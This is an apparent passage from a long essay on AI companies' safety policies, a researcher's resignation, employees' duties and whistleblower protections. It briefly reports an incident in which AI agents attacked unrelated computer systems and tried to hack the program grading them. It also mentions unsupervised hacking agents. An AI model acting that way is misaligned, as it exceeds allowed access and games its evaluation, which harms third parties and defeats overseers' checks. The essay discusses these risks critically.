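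He's right about those developers, but they may not be the only ones. If four of the five companies reason alike and the fifth is determined to go on, the four could still stop and leave it without close competitors. Whether that would be safer depends on whether the fifth would then slow down.

### Who estimates the numbers

Anthropic's leaders have to estimate how dangerous their company and its rivals are, and they have a large financial stake in the answer. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is very concerned about AI, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

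Employees have a stake too, because Anthropic pays them partly in shares. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that someone in his position shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. Another employee wrote that he had hardly ever thought about his shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A sceptic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

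Experiments support the sceptic. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same evidence about a traffic accident and had them negotiate a settlement, one as the injured person and the other as the defendant. When people learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Those who knew their role first seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own favour, even though they were paid for accurately predicting what a judge would award.

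This is only indirect evidence about AI developers, who have more time and expertise. It is also less worrying in Carlsmith's case, because he published his main views on AI risk before he had a side. Karnofsky gives more direct evidence from inside Anthropic. He writes that its risk assessment "was subject to distortive pressures" when an unfavourable result could have triggered requirements that the company saw no realistic way to meet. In the example above, the answer is wrong if Anthropic misjudges its own risk by just over one percentage point. Feynman found that NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the shuttle's risk differed by a factor of about a thousand.

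### From fixed limits to conditional ones

A company that doesn't trust its future judgment can make promises in advance. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report, says the policy's central promise was never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

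Anthropic gives its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current in early December. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now thinks the risk that matters is the total from everyone's models. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise before having to pause because of it.

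The new policy separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be Anthropic's own unilateral commitments. The two sets differ greatly for AI that could take over the work of AI researchers. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system make a strong argument that the system won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state's hackers try to steal it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its development work, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. It will follow the stricter recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

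Karnofsky defends the change as an improvement rather than a sad necessity. He writes that the old policy always allowed for revision, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for people thinking it had bound itself to pause. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff couldn't reach the goal, so they could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

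But he also gives a good argument for firm promises. Making it hard to trick Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed it without a policy very much like the old one.

The first proposal for such policies had an escape clause that demanded more of companies. Karnofsky developed the idea with METR, which suggested in 2023 that a company might continue past its limits if its rivals were dangerous enough and it had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was "no longer safe". Karnofsky would now tone this language down. That seems a pity, because a company that has to say this publicly will want to be very sure that it has no alternative.

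OpenAI has a similar exception. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

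A promise that depends on rivals' conduct is close to an expected-value rule. Suppose a company won't release any model with more than a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. To apply that limit, it only has to estimate the risk of its own models. But if the limit no longer applies once a rival releases a model with a 5% risk, the company also has to estimate how much difference its own restraint would still make, which is an expected-value calculation. Anthropic describes its policy in similar terms, as a way to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

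The rival's conduct matters more for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from the rival's model gains little from a second one. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, the rival's model doesn't make this company's any safer. If the rival's model carries a 5% risk and this company's carries a 2% risk, and the two risks are independent, releasing both gives a risk of 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%, which is 1.9 percentage points more than the rival's model alone.

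A conditional promise still differs from maximising expected value, because a company must keep it as long as its rivals keep theirs, even when breaking it would do more good. In that respect it resembles Davis's agreement among engineers. But under that agreement, Lund couldn't have defended himself by saying that another booster company would have approved the launch.

### Pacing the frontier together

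An agreement among all the developers would take away the excuse that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. Anthropic moved towards this during 2026. In June, Quartz (2026) reported, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, called for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI together. In September Amodei published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026):

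1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he wasn't proposing to stop training new models.

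*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman quickly agreed, as did Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic access to data centres. But Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Karpf objects that its evaluators lack a banking supervisor's power to call on government penalties. The second step may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. NSPE broke that law when it banned its members from competing on price. Amodei accepts that companies would need the government's support.

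The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suspected a different motive. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that Amodei was making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". A pause at today's level of capability would benefit whoever is ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models. In October the company promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

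On 30 November Amodei went further. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also delayed a large training run by six weeks and agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

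Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed these steps but estimated that they would buy little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
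| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. But even the legal version is well below the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic's strategy undermines itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its standard of good safety is still woefully inadequate. He also cites a footnote where Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If Anthropic could have most of its good influence without leading, it has less excuse for speeding everyone up by staying in the lead.

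Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts some of this reasoning, and would resume development if China proved determined to race regardless. But he would pause first and try very hard to negotiate, whereas Amodei would negotiate while the companies keep building.

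## The resignation of Jacob Coxon: what duty asks of AI staff

Most Anthropic employees, unlike Amodei, cannot decide what the company builds, only whether to help build it. On 8 September 2026 one of them, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

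### Coxon's charge and his colleagues' replies

Coxon's criticism was narrower than it sounded. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he distinguished between his two employers. He believed OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

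Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular rule. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected it eventually would, because companies that have to race have to cut corners. He also thought people there sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead.

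Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff have to stay for six before any of their stock vests (becomes theirs to keep). This is good evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction are advertising, since an employee who wanted to profit from hype would have waited another two months. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but it's hard to see how accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would make those shares more valuable.

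Evan Hubinger, who kept his job, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the risk at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who also kept his job, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

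### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks all three are wrong about superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. He doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He worries about a narrow type of agent that has hacking tools and few safeguards and runs for days without supervision. He wants the companies to stop making that type more powerful.

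Newport was nevertheless furious with Hubinger and Marks. As he sees it, they announced that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably couldn't prevent it from going off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping. This objection works even if the danger isn't real. Suppose a man fires a gun at a stranger, believing that one of its ten chambers is loaded. Most people would blame him even if the gun turned out to be empty.

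Newport's comparison isn't quite fair to either of them. Neither said he had no interest in stopping, and Marks gave reasons why the companies carry on. Both also work on making AI safer, so they are more like someone trying to unload the gun than the man holding it. The comparison better fits executives and researchers who make models more capable, as Coxon did. But people who spend years on safety while their company keeps adding to the danger should ask whether it would have been allowed to continue without the reassurance their presence gives.

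Newport thinks giving up the dangerous type of agent would cost the companies almost nothing. That seems too optimistic, because customers increasingly pay for agents that can work alone for hours. But his proposal suggests that staff have choices besides building everything the company wants or resigning.

### From X to the hearing room

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, notes that the House had only four working days left before the November election. He also quotes an anonymous senior Democrat, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also dismissed the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an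 extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Michael thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that hack into computer systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, among the five witnesses. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, recommended requiring AI companies to have outside evaluators in-house while the companies develop models and use them internally. If Congress did that, the public would depend less on employees willing to risk their careers.

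Coxon testified to the New York City Council five days later. He put the chance of humanity losing control of AI on the current path at more than half. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said AI now writes most of the companies' code and staff no longer check it very carefully. The claim about code may be more useful to lawmakers, because an inspector could check it. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta couldn't put a number on the worst-case risk, although Hubinger had done so in public a month earlier.

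It's unclear how much Coxon achieved. Izaguirre (2026) points out in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed within days of his resignation that AI development should slow down. But OpenAI's leaders had voiced similar fears a few days before he resigned, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

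The worry then spread inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, was told by more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, but warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

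Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how typical they are. Six days after her article appeared, Anthropic announced its pause on general releases of new advanced models. It may have decided on this earlier, but the timing fits the idea that staff can influence the company without resigning.

### Staying, refusing, warning and leaving

An employee who thinks the work is too dangerous can stay and try to make it safer, refuse particular tasks, warn managers, warn the public, or leave, and can combine these. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all warned the public, but Coxon left while the other two stayed.

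Professional duty and expected-value reasoning both support warning managers. Engineers' duty of notification starts with the employer, and a memo is worth writing because the employee gives up so little by sending it. But managers can ignore memos, and neither duty nor expected value determines how many an employee should send before going further. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has since left, tried to stop Google from making a deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. As Stan recounts, Turner told the council that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing the document.

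The next step is harder under the engineers' rule, which suits cases like Boisjoly's, where managers overrule an engineer's judgment about a specific part. Nobody had overruled Coxon on anything that specific. Anthropic's leaders already agreed with him that the technology might be catastrophic, so he had little to report to them. The rule would then have him go to an appropriate authority, but no American law sets up a regulator to license frontier models. He could have written to the Commerce Department, but it hadn't published its standards for blocking a model.

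Professional duty is clearest when it requires refusing a particular task. If a manager asks a researcher to switch off monitoring to meet a deadline, or to leave a bad result out of a safety report, she should say no, as Lund should have. It's less clear whether she may make a model better at mathematics when she thinks the whole programme is too dangerous. The NSPE code requires engineers to withdraw from a project if the client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, but nobody has written such standards for superintelligence.

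Refusing a task has little expected value if a colleague does it the next morning, and the person who refuses may lose some influence. Refusal has much more expected value when many people refuse together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

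Whether an employee should stay or leave depends partly on the job. If Coxon was right about the danger, his own work on pretraining was adding to it. In that case, duty and expected value both favour stopping that work, although expected-value reasoning would also have allowed him to move to a safety team instead of leaving the industry.

A safety researcher has a more difficult choice. Suppose her work would lower the extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, and her replacement would do 90% as well. By staying, she lowers the risk by 1 in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Now suppose that resigning in public has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about a law that cuts the risk by one percentage point. Resigning then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which saves 80,000 lives in expectation, so she should resign. But if the chance is less than 1 in 10,000, she should stay. Nobody can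 estimate the effect of one resignation that precisely, so she can use the calculation to identify what matters but can't rely on it to make the decision.

A researcher might do better to stay and speak out, as Hubinger did, because she would keep most of the benefit of her research. Coxon's warning was more credible because he had given up money to make it, while Hubinger's was striking, as The Next Web noted, because the company pays him to solve the problem.

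A defender of duty can also argue that Hubinger may stay, because he has been very frank. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can keep inspecting it without doing wrong, as long as he doesn't approve it or let the owner use his name to reassure people. But safety researchers do more than inspect, which weakens the analogy. Techniques that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell, so a safety researcher may speed up the race she is trying to make less dangerous.

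Warning the public can also mean disclosing secrets. Coxon mostly reported opinions he had heard from colleagues and revealed little about how the models work. Mills's sources went further and described the behaviour of unreleased models. A news website may not count as an appropriate authority under the engineers' code. Someone who reasons by expected value would weigh the good the leak might do against the harm. For example, executives who fear leaks may stop discussing dangers with their staff.

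### Whether AI work is a profession

The engineers' duty applies to AI researchers only if they belong to a profession that has such a duty. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that they don't belong to one. AI companies had been publishing ethical principles much like those of medicine, and he thought these would achieve less in AI without the institutions that make medicine's principles work.

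Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of making the patient well, and doctors have a duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of users and the public. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common tradition. Doctors can use tested methods, such as hospital ethics committees, to turn principles into decisions. They can also lose their licences if they behave badly enough, a penalty AI developers don't face because they aren't licensed.

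Accountability has changed the most since 2019. California now requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access. But these arrangements apply to companies, and an individual researcher can still ignore every ethical code without losing the right to practise. Companies also have many more safety tests than in 2019, though according to Hubinger nobody has a proven safety method for superintelligence. Their aims have changed less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but it has also sold shares on the stock market since Coxon left.

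The lack of a licence matters less than it might seem, because most American engineers don't have one either. NCEES, which runs the American licensing exams for engineers, introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

On Michael Davis's account, people take on the duty of engineers by claiming to be engineers. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't name a profession. The July letter comes closer to the kind of agreement Davis describes, because people from competing companies signed it. But the signers asked for a way to slow down and didn't promise one another that they would refuse anything.

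An AI researcher who isn't a professional still has moral duties. The ordinary constraint against exposing other people to a large chance of death applies to everybody, and Coxon appealed to it with his phrase about gambling with people's lives. But he had no assurance that the next person to take his job would object to the same things. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than to those of individual employees. That makes sense if employees can't rely on one another.

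### Testing a code of ethics

AI researchers could at least adopt a code of ethics, and computing professionals already have one from the ACM. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested its effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 scenarios, each involving an ethical problem at work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, and found no observable difference between their answers and those of a control group.

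An experiment with 168 people could easily miss a small effect, and the participants risked nothing by giving a noble answer. But larger tests of moral reminders have also been disappointing. In 2008 psychologists reported that people cheated less on a puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In a replication published in 2018, 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 people, and those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved very slightly more puzzles than the others.

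These results count against handing out a code as a way to improve a company's decisions. They count less against Davis, whose argument depends on engineers relying on one another. Someone who reads the ACM code alone and then answers questions about imaginary people has no colleagues to rely on. A better test would compare workplaces where refusing unsafe work is normal with workplaces where it isn't, but the two groups would probably differ in many other ways.

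### Saunders's principles for people in a race

William Saunders worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years and left in 2024. That August he published *Principles for the AGI Race*, which he wrote for people whose decisions could affect everyone while rivals are trying to get ahead of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

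Several of his principles concern who decides and on what evidence. He holds that people should seek authority for their decisions that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, that they shouldn't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater, and that they shouldn't give power to unaccountable people or organisations. The rule about evidence combines expected-value reasoning with professional duty. It compares benefits with harms, but it also puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as NASA normally did before a launch.

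Saunders advises racers to have an exit strategy, keep their information about rivals accurate, weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the dangers of racing, and seriously look for an alternative. This advice would have helped Rotblat's colleagues. An employee can test for an exit strategy without seeing secret plans by asking her managers what they would have to learn about OpenAI or China in order to stop. If they have no answer, they probably have no exit strategy. Coxon's complaint about excessive fear of rivals suggests that Anthropic's information about them may not be very good.

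Saunders also tells people to notice when they can no longer keep to their own principles. This is probably the hardest of his rules to follow, because people's standards can slip gradually, as they did with the shuttle's seals. A researcher joining a company could write down what would make her leave and give the list to a friend who doesn't work there.

### Protection for people who warn

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused in 2024, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

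That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
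- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared weren't regulated. Coxon had the same difficulty, since racing to build superintelligence is legal.

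California has partly closed this gap. A state law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Hubinger would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't. The law wouldn't have protected Coxon's post on X in any case.

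European law gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They can protect someone who speaks to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report or if the danger to the public is imminent. The whistleblower must still have reasonable grounds to think the company has broken the law.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, and companies couldn't use employment contracts to remove that protection. New York City's council is considering a bill from its speaker, Julie Menin, that would give whistleblowers part of any fine resulting from their report (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Menin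 thinks whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026).

A reward could make up for some of what employees lose by speaking out, but the fine would have to be large. If the whistleblower's share were 30%, someone who gave up $3 million in stock would need a $10 million fine to break even. And the city can't fine a company for doing something dangerous but legal, so the bill would have paid Coxon nothing for his warning.

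### Whether to make AI work shameful

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon also called on other AI staff to rethink their work. Some critics would put more pressure on them. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *A Moral Backlash against AI Will Probably Slow Down AGI Development* (2023) that moral stigma could slow AI sooner than laws could, partly by making it harder for companies to hire. Newport thinks the companies' conduct should make people angry and calls a proposed boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI "a good start".

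Shame has some advantages over law. AI companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers who could easily find other work, and these researchers' friends can disapprove of what they do without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Shame is also part of how professions work. An engineer who knowingly approved an unsafe bridge would expect other engineers to think less of her, even if no court punished her.

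But stigma may drive out the people who care most about safety. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this worry in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) to explain why people concerned about AI safety had mostly stayed on friendly terms with AI companies. The companies most likely to respond to pressure are the ones that already care about safety, so a campaign against all of them could leave the less careful ones in the lead.

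The same thing could happen inside a company. Suppose that 30 of its 100 researchers are especially careful, and that 20 of them leave because of stigma, but only 5 of the other 70 do. The company loses a quarter of its researchers, which should slow it down, but the share who are especially careful falls from 30% to 13%. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the delay matters more than the loss of careful researchers.

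Stigma can also punish honesty. Newport was angry with Hubinger and Marks for what they admitted. If they had kept quiet or said AI was perfectly safe, he would have had no quotation to be angry about. Other employees will have noticed, and some may decide to keep their estimates to themselves.

Critics could avoid much of this by shaming particular conduct, such as hiding a test result, rather than everyone who works for the company. Engineers, for example, don't look down on people just for building bridges. Someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence will find this too lenient, because careful researchers also help build it. Carlsmith agrees that nobody should be building it yet, but works at Anthropic anyway. He would probably feel the stigma more than a colleague who had never worried about building superintelligence.
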